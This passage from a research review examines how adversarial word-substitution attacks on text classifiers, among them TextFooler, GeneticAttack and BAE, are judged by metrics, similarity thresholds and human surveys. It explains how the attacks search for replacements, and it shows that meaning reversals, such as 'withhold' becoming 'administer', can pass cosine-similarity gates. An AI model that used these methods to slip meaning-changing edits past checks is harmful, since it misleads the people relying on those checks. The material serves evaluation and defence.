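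They report that 90 per cent of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. This figure leaves out the poorly rated pairs that also scored above 78, so it does not show that pairs above the cut-off are usually good. The cut-off can also reject readable sentences. "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" scored 54 because two misspellings take up much of a short sentence. The system translated it as "This is. in 1969.", losing the month, yet the measured damage was zero. The reference also began with "This is", whereas the system's earlier translation, "This was in July 1969", did not.

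### When one word reverses the meaning

Overlap scores have a more serious problem with replaced words. If the drug sentence becomes "The drug is not safe for young children", BLEU is again 0.50, because one word in the same position has changed. chrF rises to 0.88, because "not" differs from "now" by one letter, while "nwo" has two letters out of place. The sentence with the reversed meaning therefore scores higher than the one with the harmless typing error, and it would pass a cut-off of 78. Michel notes that later researchers used these metrics as rewards when training a program to generate attacks. Such a reward would push the program towards words like "not".

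In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested automatic scores on six attacks that replace words in restaurant and film reviews to fool sentiment classifiers. Three of them, FGM, FGVM and DeepFool, adapt image attacks by shifting the word vectors and then substituting the nearest real words. These three often produced incoherent text. TYC also substitutes nearby words, but one at a time. HotFlip searches for the replacement that most increases the classifier's error. TextFooler needs only the classifier's output scores, and its replacements must pass checks on meaning and part of speech.

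Stronger attacks usually damage the text more, so Xu and colleagues compared attacks at similar levels of classifier accuracy. They measured word overlap with BLEU and meaning with a sentence encoder. For fluency, they first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but it rated some word salad as very acceptable. They instead measured how much each attack lowered the length-adjusted probability that XLNet, another language model, assigned to the text. They left validity, or whether a text keeps its label, to people because they considered it inherently a human decision.

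Crowdworkers then judged the three best attacks, with 50 texts for each attack and accuracy level. They saw the original and altered texts together and said whether one was a good paraphrase of the other (yes, somewhat or no). For naturalness and sentiment they saw the altered text alone. Workers had to score at least 80 per cent on control questions, and they also rated 50 unaltered reviews as a baseline. The results for paraphrasing on short restaurant reviews, where the classifier's original accuracy was 96.8 per cent, were as follows:

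| Attack | Accuracy after attack | BLEU | Encoder similarity | Paraphrases, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, weaker | 92.5% | 92.6 | 66.5 | Poor |
| HotFlip, stronger | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | Poor |
| TYC, weaker | 91.7% | 64.7 | 38.9 | Poor |
| TYC, stronger | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | Poor |
| TextFooler, stronger | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | Better |

The weaker HotFlip attack has the highest BLEU score in the table, even though people thought its paraphrases were poor. TextFooler has the highest sentence-encoder score, and the raters also rated it highest. Xu and colleagues conclude that encoder scores were generally consistent with human judgement and that BLEU was less effective. Their fluency score also agreed well with the ratings of naturalness.

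This compares only a few attacks, so it provides little evidence of how well the encoder judges single texts. TextFooler also had an advantage because it rejects replacements that lower a sentence-encoder score. The size of its lead on the encoder score therefore depends on that check, although the raters' preference for its paraphrases does not. The comparison also doesn't show how high such a score must be before people agree that the meaning has survived.

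All three attacks also damaged validity by sacrificing the original sentiment to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues say that the attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the opinion. The researchers excluded HotFlip's character changes, so their results cover only word replacements and don't show how BLEU or the encoder would handle misspellings.

### The metrics that came later

Translation researchers have since moved towards metrics built on neural networks. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes how BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, then matches words across the two texts by cosine similarity. BLEURT and COMET are models trained to predict human ratings of translations. Researchers have tested all three on altered text, but they mostly altered the translations rather than the source sentences, which an attacker would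 change.

*MENLI* (2022) tested whether metrics scored a paraphrase that shared few words with the original above a near-copy that contained an important error. When the error was in a name, number or pronoun, most standard metrics did so only about 29 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When words were missing, added or jumbled, the figure was roughly 80 to 100 per cent. Metrics based on natural language inference, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, were much better on errors in names, numbers and negation, but close to guessing on errors of fluency.

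Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the opposite fault. They searched for small changes to English translations of German text that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation, then asked people to rate 2,800 of the altered translations and their originals. When "a large pot" became "a large casserole", COMET's score fell by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by about 1. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, attack and year they tested, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. Because they had selected changes that caused large falls, this shows that such cases are easy to find but doesn't show that they are typical.

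Spelling changes rarely produced such large falls. An attack that altered characters succeeded on only 7 to 18 per cent of translations. One that used a language model to replace or insert words succeeded on about 99 per cent of translations when the score under attack was BERTScore or BLEURT, and on about 21 per cent when it was COMET.

Huang and Baldwin also explain why they could not use a sentence encoder to confirm that their changes preserved meaning. A translation metric is also roughly a measure of similar meaning, so if the two scores conflict, either could be wrong, and they needed human ratings to decide which.

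WMT (2026), the latest round of the annual machine-translation competition, includes a separate task for challenge sets, which are collections of deliberately difficult examples for testing evaluation systems.

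## Synonym substitution: setting similarity thresholds by human judgement

An attack that replaces words with synonyms needs a rule for which replacements are close enough in meaning. The usual rule is a minimum similarity score from word vectors or a sentence encoder. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose that minimum. They examined two attacks with high reported success rates, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, and then rebuilt TextFooler with stricter thresholds.

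### How the two attacks search

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. It ranks the words in a text by how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls when each one is deleted. Starting with the top-ranked word, it looks up the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors and discards those that are a different part of speech or that lower the sentence's similarity score too far. If some of the remaining candidates make the classifier fail, TextFooler picks whichever of those has the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 215 words, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent by changing about 6 per cent of the words.

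Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) designed GeneticAttack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It works on 60 altered versions of a text at once. To make a replacement, it picks a word at random and finds up to eight neighbours within a distance limit. It keeps the four that are most likely in that position according to a language model, and inserts whichever moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. It then combines pairs of versions, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier. Each new version takes each word at random from one of its two parents, then receives one more replacement. Limited to 20 generations and to changing 20 per cent of the words, GeneticAttack fooled a sentiment classifier on 97 per cent of reviews. Making the replacements one after another, without combining versions, worked on only 52 per cent.

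### Cosine thresholds as gates

Both attacks use word vectors that have been counter-fitted, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. A candidate is allowed only if its cosine similarity to the original word meets a threshold. Suppose the original word's vector is (4, 3) and there are three candidates. All four vectors have length 5, so each candidate's cosine similarity is its dot product with (4, 3), divided by 25.

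| Candidate | Calculation | Cosine | Angle | Passes 0.5 | Passes 0.75 | Passes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / 25 | 0.96 | 16° | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (5, 0) | (20 + 0) / 25 | 0.80 | 37° | Yes | Yes | No |
| (0, 5) | (0 + 15) / 25 | 0.60 | 53° | Yes | No | No |

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's cosine threshold was 0.5 and GeneticAttack's was 0.75. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for TextFooler in their paper, but according to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the program they released used 0.5. GeneticAttack limits distance instead of cosine. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so TextAttack's limit of 0.5 on squared distance is equivalent to a minimum cosine of 0.75.

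TextFooler's second check compares sentences using the Universal Sentence Encoder. According to comments in TextAttack, the original code forgot to divide an angle by π. With the correct calculation, the threshold of 0.5 would have allowed sentence vectors up to 90 degrees apart. The mistake made the check stricter by reducing this limit to about 29 degrees, or a cosine of 0.88. TextAttack's implementation does not apply this check to texts shorter than 15 words. The check also compares each new version of a text with the previous one instead of the original, so a series of small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

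### Four constraints on a successful example

Morris and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it fools the model and meets whichever of four constraints suit the situation. They illustrate each constraint with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | What it requires | A line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
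| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

Synonym attacks aim to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion, so Morris and colleagues tested them on those three constraints. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker, for example, has to keep it grammatical. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct label, but changing "why" to "wherefore" could change the label without changing the meaning if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

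### What people and a grammar checker found

For each attack and dataset, ten crowdworkers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning in each of 100 successful examples. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 out of 5 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below the required 4. These averages don't isolate the difference between the attacks, because TextFooler targeted BERT and GeneticAttack targeted an older type of network. Ratings of individual texts were noisy. On average, only 5.09 of the ten crowdworkers gave the most common answer, without correcting for chance agreement. The average scores are more dependable because they cover hundreds of texts.

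The threshold of 4 may be demanding for long texts. Two identical film reviews averaged only 4.13 in Meng and Wattenhofer's study, which asked about similarity. Morris and colleagues report no ratings of identical pairs. But this would not explain a score of 2.70.

The attacks' designers had obtained more favourable results. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label altered reviews, and 92.3 per cent of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated similarity from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), with an average of 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small perceived difference, although the middle of the scale is 2.5. Jin and colleagues had two judges mark each pair as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. TextFooler's examples from MR, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, averaged 0.91. Morris and colleagues'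 workers gave TextFooler's MR examples 3.37 out of 5, equivalent to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies also used different judges and attacked different models, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap, but Morris and colleagues would expect a question about similarity to produce higher scores.

Grammatical errors probably helped people tell altered MR sentences from originals, which they did with 69.2 per cent accuracy. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's examples and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, wrong verb forms after "to", as in "want to knew", rose from 2 to 123, and cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

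### Raising the thresholds

To set a new threshold for words, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. They then generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. Agreement between the judges was also slightly higher, with an average of 5.6 of the ten choosing the most common answer.

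The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search, applies both new thresholds and rejects any change that adds an error according to LanguageTool. Where TextFooler had turned a film's "clever bits" into "clever smithereens", TFAdjusted produced "clever traits". Usually it found nothing at all. These are the results of the two attacks against BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
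|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

People's accuracy at telling altered MR sentences from originals fell to 58.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The altered sentences were a real improvement in naturalness, but people could still detect them slightly more often than by chance.

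The success rate fell because the stricter thresholds removed invalid examples along with an unknown number of valid ones. The paper reports average ratings but not the share of TextFooler's examples that reached 4. If only a fifth of its IMDB successes had done so, TextFooler would have produced valid examples for 17 per cent of the reviews, more than TFAdjusted's total of 13.9 per cent. The stricter thresholds also let some bad examples through, since an average of about 4 normally includes texts rated lower.

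Morris and colleagues also removed each gate in turn to see which had made the difference:

| Gate removed from TFAdjusted | Success on IMDB | Success on Yelp | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence encoder | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word vectors | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word threshold matters most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1 per cent of IMDB reviews, even though every change still had to pass a sentence threshold of 0.98. One likely reason is that replacing a few words hardly changes the vector of a text with over 200 words. A sentence threshold that looks strict may therefore reject few changes to long documents. Nobody rated the examples produced under these looser constraints, so it is unclear how many of the extra successes kept their original meaning.

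From the MR training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Although TFAdjusted's examples were better, adding either set to the training data did not make the classifier significantly harder to attack. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary text, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly.

### Better search or looser constraints?

Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, including 95.8 against 70.0 per cent on SNLI. Since the two attacks differed in both their search and their constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints. On MR with TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time and TextFooler's 91.1 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 86.6 per cent for TextFooler on MR.) With TFAdjusted's constraints, the figures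 were 12.0 and 10.6 per cent, a difference that could be chance. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. However, its search needed far fewer queries under those constraints, 77 per text compared with about 3,200 for the genetic search.

The genetic search's result of 12.0 per cent suggests that TextFooler's quick search was not the main reason for TFAdjusted's low success rate. But both searches choose from the same kind of candidate list, which contains few good replacements. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, according to the dictionary database WordNet. Another 1.01 were synonyms in the wrong sense, like "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend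 it". WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, so these counts are probably too low. Still, an attack with few good candidates will often fail even if the classifier has many weaknesses. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion of Morris and colleagues that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks, but it doesn't show that few valid adversarial examples exist.

Chiang and Lee also found that raising the word threshold favours inflected forms, such as "films" for "film", over true synonyms, because inflected forms tend to have higher cosines. They measured how well word cosines separate synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.980 against antonyms, because of counter-fitting, 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.433 against inflected forms. LanguageTool often misses the grammatical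 errors that inflected forms introduce. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues' finding that TFAdjusted introduced no grammatical errors therefore shows only that LanguageTool detected none.

### Whether the thresholds transfer

The 0.98 threshold is specific to one sentence encoder, a version of BERT trained to score similarity. TextFooler had used a different encoder, so its own threshold is not on the same scale. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares six encoders with human similarity ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 for one encoder and 0.19 for another. Depending on the encoder, a threshold of 0.8 accepted from 17.5 to 84.5 per cent of the pairs, while people rated 24.5 per cent of them that highly.

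Tacheny corrects each encoder's scores by fitting a rising curve that converts its cosines into human ratings. Of the pairs with a score of at least 0.8, people also rated 29 to 73 per cent that high when the scores were uncorrected, and 79 to 86 per cent when they were corrected. The correction depended on the instructions given to the raters, and the corrected scores did not match human ratings on two datasets that were rated differently. A rising curve also keeps pairs in the same order, so it can't help when an encoder scores a harmful change above a harmless one.

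Encoders can score a reversal of meaning as more similar than a harmless rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding, and the cosine between the two versions is 0.96. Negating one of the two versions raises the cosine to 0.98, so a threshold of 0.97 would reject the harmless change and accept the reversal.

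Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same problem in a working AI system that used cosine similarity to check whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. The check missed all 56 harmful changes in the test, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.9608. Raising the threshold from 0.60 would not have worked well, because harmful changes scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993. The test sets were small and came from one project. Frias also found that the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups scored a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time when both had the same number of words in common with the original. The choice of encoder can therefore matter more than the threshold. For synonym attacks, the threshold needs new human ratings whenever the encoder,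 dataset or attack changes.

### People as attackers

People might find good replacements that automatic searches miss. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers attack a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. After three practice tasks, participants had to make at least 15 attempts per review, using an interface that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its response after every change. They fooled the classifier on 86 per cent of reviews when any replacement was allowed, but on only 48.8 per cent when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Experienced researchers did even worse.

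Mozes and colleagues ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews. Besides TextFooler and a faster variant of GeneticAttack, they used BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, and SememePSO, which matches words by their basic units of meaning. Other people then rated the results, and each text received between three and four ratings on average.

| Attacker | Success | Successful examples that kept their sentiment | Queries per successful example | Examples with added grammatical errors |
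|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 | 34.7% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

People needed far fewer queries than the algorithms, but their examples were the least likely to be valid. They produced valid examples for roughly 28 per cent of reviews, compared with 92 per cent for TextFooler (multiplying the first two columns). Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, naturalness did not differ statistically significantly between the human attacks and any of the algorithms. One possible reason for the participants' low validity is that the interface showed them immediately whether they had fooled the classifier, but not whether they had kept the meaning.

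TextFooler's 93 per cent is compatible with the low ratings in Morris and colleagues' study because the two studies measured different things. In one example, TextFooler reversed the meaning of "one of the dullest movies" by changing it to "one of the neatest movies". Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. A long review can keep its label even when several sentences lose their original meaning, so label checks are easy to pass for long texts and are weak evidence that the replacements were synonyms.

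Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, removed the restriction to single words. They asked people and Llama 3.3, a large language model, to rewrite personal stories so that a lie detector would misjudge them, with up to ten attempts each. To check validity, they had 349 other people rate how realistically each story followed from a short summary of the original. Human rewrites scored lower than the originals, but the model's did not. The researchers therefore discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, about a quarter, and none of the model's. The remaining human rewrites succeeded about 52 per cent of the time, both at making lies pass as truth and at making truth pass as lies. Llama made lies pass as truth in 90.6 per cent of cases, but made truth pass as lies in only 4.2 per cent.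 Pfründer and colleagues describe the human examples in the earlier sentiment study as valid more often than the automatic ones, but that study's figures for sentiment show the opposite.

### Language models as writers and checkers

Using a language model to propose replacements doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning. BERT-style models suggest words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), people checked examples from an attack of this kind on fact-checking texts. Only 7 per cent kept the original meaning, while 63 per cent changed it and 30 per cent were nonsense, although the attack had done well on automatic scores. Nearly all of these examples targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have forced more drastic changes.

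Generative models can follow instructions about meaning. *FLEX* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, has GPT-3.5 choose at most two important words in a question and replace them with similar ones. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write whole adversarial texts against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, aiming to keep them natural and similar in meaning. *Q-FAKER* adds to its automatic scores ratings from ChatGPT and from four people, who judged the label, meaning and naturalness of each text. The human ratings favoured its method, but the panel was small.

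Researchers also replace the similarity threshold with an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares items in place of a person. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering text without changing its meaning, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs of texts three times each. It also measured how many characters had changed, to guard against counting trivial edits as successes. This measurement doesn't test whether the judge would detect a small edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "withhold" with "administer". Testing that requires comparing the judge's ratings with people's on pairs of this kind.

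## Altered reviews: a survey of 378 readers

Morris and colleagues based their thresholds on judgements of two attacks, with ten raters per text. Most other attacks had received less scrutiny. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that introduced text attacks and found that three used no human judges and eight used between two and six. They therefore put examples from nine attacks into one questionnaire, mixed in unaltered reviews, and collected answers from 378 adults.

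### How the survey worked

All nine attacks work at the level of words. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take their replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. FGA (a faster version of GeneticAttack), IGA and PSO evolve an altered text from the original. Kuleshov, PWWS and TextFooler use greedy searches, which make the change that helps most at each step. The researchers ran all nine against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to label film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp as positive or negative. The attacks produced 25,283 successful examples, and the survey used a sample of these, none longer than 50 words.

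Participants first read five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, one at a time. For each, they chose a sentiment label, said whether the grammar was correct, rated how clear the meaning was from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who answered "computer-altered" also marked the suspect words. In the second part, all participants marked the suspect words in four more altered reviews, knowing how many words had changed. Finally, they saw these four reviews side by side with the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammatical errors and preserved the meaning.

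The researchers recruited 178 volunteers through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. The other 200 participants came from Prolific, a website that supplies people for paid studies, and received £3 for about 18 minutes' work. All the valid Prolific submissions passed two attention checks. The paper describes no attention checks for the volunteers.

### Labels and suspicion

Participants gave 71.86 per cent of the altered reviews the right sentiment label. Dyrmishi and colleagues take the other 28.14 per cent as evidence that the attacks had changed how people understood the text. But participants also mislabelled 11.22 per cent of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of the error. The alterations had a larger effect on suspicion, as participants called 60.33 per cent of altered reviews computer-altered, compared with 21.43 per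 cent of unaltered ones, a difference of about 39 points.

| Source of the text | Right label | Called computer-altered | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
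| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |

Participants' labelling of reviews altered by IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA showed no statistically significant difference from their labelling of unaltered reviews. BAE and CLARE did far worse. Participants labelled their texts correctly only slightly more often than chance, yet found them less suspicious than most. This is probably because language models tend to propose antonyms as readily as synonyms. Ranking the attacks by naturalness alone would have put these two near the top.

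An attacker who needs to fool readers as well as a classifier needs texts that readers label correctly and don't find suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many reviews met both conditions, but their two overall rates imply that between 12 and 40 per cent of the altered reviews did, compared with between 67 and 79 per cent of the unaltered ones. The attack success rates reported for these methods therefore greatly overstate how often they would work on a system whose output people read.

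Participants were also fairly good at finding the changed words. In reviews they had already called computer-altered, they marked 45.28 per cent of the changed words. When they knew how many to look for, they found 52.38 per cent, ranging from 39.4 per cent for CLARE to 65.9 per cent for Kuleshov. Based on the published counts of how heavily the texts were altered, random marking would probably have found about a quarter.

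Suspicion fell steeply as clarity rose:

| Clarity rating of an altered review | Called computer-altered |
|---|---|
| 1 (not clear) | 86.8% |
| 2 (barely clear) | 75.7% |
| 3 (almost clear) | 56.7% |
| 4 (very clear) | 25.5% |

Altered reviews with the top clarity rating drew hardly more suspicion than unaltered reviews did overall. Part of this link between clarity and suspicion may come from readers keeping their answers consistent, since the same person answered both questions about a text, one straight after the other. The link is still the survey's strongest clue to what makes readers suspicious.

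Participants' command of English made no difference to how they labelled the reviews, but it made some difference to how often they suspected a computer had altered them. Those with professional proficiency called 64.6 per cent of altered reviews computer-altered, compared with 57.0 per cent for native speakers and 54.8 per cent for people with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as higher accuracy, but they don't report how often each group suspected the unaltered reviews, so those with professional proficiency could equally have been more inclined to suspect any text.

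### Did grammatical errors raise suspicion?

Surprisingly, Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers were more likely to see grammatical errors in texts they took for originals than in texts they thought a computer had altered, and that perceived errors are therefore not a relevant sign of unnaturalness. Their evidence is a small table showing the percentage of altered reviews that readers called computer-altered, broken down by their answer about grammar: 44.6% for "yes", 73.0% for "no" and 63.6% for "not sure".

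The table's caption describes the figures as "according to grammar errors", which suggests that "yes" means the reader saw errors. But the form asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" there means the reader saw none. If the table lists the answers as participants gave them, the finding reverses, and readers would have suspected 73.0 per cent of the reviews in which they saw errors and 44.6 per cent of those in which they saw none. The paper does not make clear which reading is correct.

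Other results in the paper support the reversal. CLARE had the highest error rate in the first part of the questionnaire, 53.8 per cent, but the lowest rate of added errors in the last part, 16.4 per cent. BERT-Attack had the lowest rate in the first part, 23.7 per cent, and the highest in the last, 55.4 per cent. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two columns is −0.91. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn against comparing the columns because participants judged different texts in each part. However, both sets of texts were random samples from the same attacks, so sampling could hardly have reversed the ranking. If the first column actually shows the percentage of texts that respected grammar, the two parts agree.

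Reversing the answers would also remove a discrepancy between readers and LanguageTool. According to the paper, readers saw fewer errors in reviews with more words changed, whereas LanguageTool found more. Dyrmishi and colleagues take this as a sign that people perceive grammar differently from a checker. After the correction, both would find more errors in the more heavily altered reviews.

Grammatical errors therefore seem more likely than not to have raised suspicion. Even if they did, they would matter less than clarity, since the gap between "yes" and "no" is 28 points and the gap between the lowest and highest clarity ratings is 61.

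Later accounts of the survey contain no correction. The conference slides by Dyrmishi and colleagues show the same three figures with the same label, and Dyrmishi's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, repeats both the table and the conclusion. Dyrmishi's later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, gives a milder version of the conclusion, that minor mistakes mattered little if the meaning was clear. Anyone could settle the question by recounting the participants' answers, which Dyrmishi (2023) published as *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*.

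### The grammar checker and the readers

LanguageTool found errors in 17.7 per cent of the altered reviews. Participants who saw the original alongside said that the attack had added errors in 40.6 per cent. The gap is more striking because LanguageTool counted any error, while the participants counted only new ones.

The gap remains whichever way the disputed answers are read. Participants who saw only the altered review found errors in 38.9 per cent of cases if the paper's column heading is right, and in roughly 44 per cent if the answers are reversed. Both figures are more than twice the checker's.

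Part of the explanation is that LanguageTool misses mistakes, as Chiang and Lee found. Readers may also count a badly chosen word as a grammatical error, which a checker built on grammar rules would not be expected to flag. The paper gives only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether the checker and the readers found errors in the same texts. Still, if an attack uses LanguageTool as a constraint, readers are likely to see errors in many of the texts that pass.

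### How far the figures apply

Dyrmishi and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covered only one task, in English, with short informal texts, and that people may react differently to longer or more formal ones. Length probably also affects whether an altered text keeps its original label. When Mozes and colleagues tested BAE on full-length IMDB reviews, 82 per cent of its successful examples kept their sentiment, compared with 55.4 per cent in this survey.

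The mix of texts also affects the results. The researchers wanted all levels of alteration, from under 5 per cent of the words to 40 per cent, to be equally common, but real attacks may not produce such a mix. The published counts also lean towards heavy alteration, with 63 per cent of the answers in the first part concerning reviews with more than a fifth of their words changed, and 27 per cent concerning reviews with more than 35 per cent changed. Suspicion rose with the number of changed words, so the overall figure of 60.33 per cent would probably be lower for an attack that makes few changes. FGA and IGA never change more than a fifth of the words, which gave them an advantage over the other seven.

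All nine attacks also predate the wide use of large language models. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* acknowledges that text from these models may look far less suspicious.

### Grading suspicion from 1 to 5

Almost every text in the survey got a yes-or-no answer from only one person, so the answers can't show how much readers agree or how suspicious a particular text is. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used a five-point scale instead, from "very confident" that a person wrote the text unaided to "very confident" that a computer altered it. They took 603 sentences from film reviews, each in five versions: the original, one with typing errors made by the Pruthi attack, and one each from GeneticAttack, TextFooler and BAE. Mechanical Turk workers rated all 3,015 texts, with three people rating each of 315 texts and one person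 rating each of the others.

Originals averaged 2.05 and altered texts 2.42, so workers generally thought both were human. The differences from the originals narrowly missed statistical significance for GeneticAttack (2.23) and TextFooler (2.24), while Pruthi (2.55) and BAE (2.68) were clearly worse. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues ranked BAE and TextFooler in the opposite order, and Tonni and colleagues say they are not sure why.

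To compare their results with the survey's, they turned the scores into verdicts in two ways:

| How "computer-altered" is defined | Altered texts | Originals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 378 readers: direct answer | 60% | 21% | 39 points |
| Five-point scale: scores of 4 or 5 | 27% | 17% | 10 points |
| Five-point scale: scores of 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% | 10 points |

Tonni and colleagues call 27 per cent "ridiculously low" and note that the looser definition aligns more closely with the survey. That is true for altered texts, but the looser definition also marks 61 per cent of the originals as suspicious. Under either definition, their workers separated altered texts from originals much less well than the survey's participants did. The difference in attacks doesn't explain this. For TextFooler alone, on sentences from the same collection of film reviews, the strict definition marks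 21 per cent of altered sentences and 17 per cent of originals as suspicious, whereas Morris and colleagues' raters called 57 per cent of TextFooler's sentences altered.

Scores depended partly on how common readers believed altered texts to be. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers, truthfully, that most of the sentences were altered. This made the workers more suspicious but no better at telling altered texts from originals. The average score rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals.

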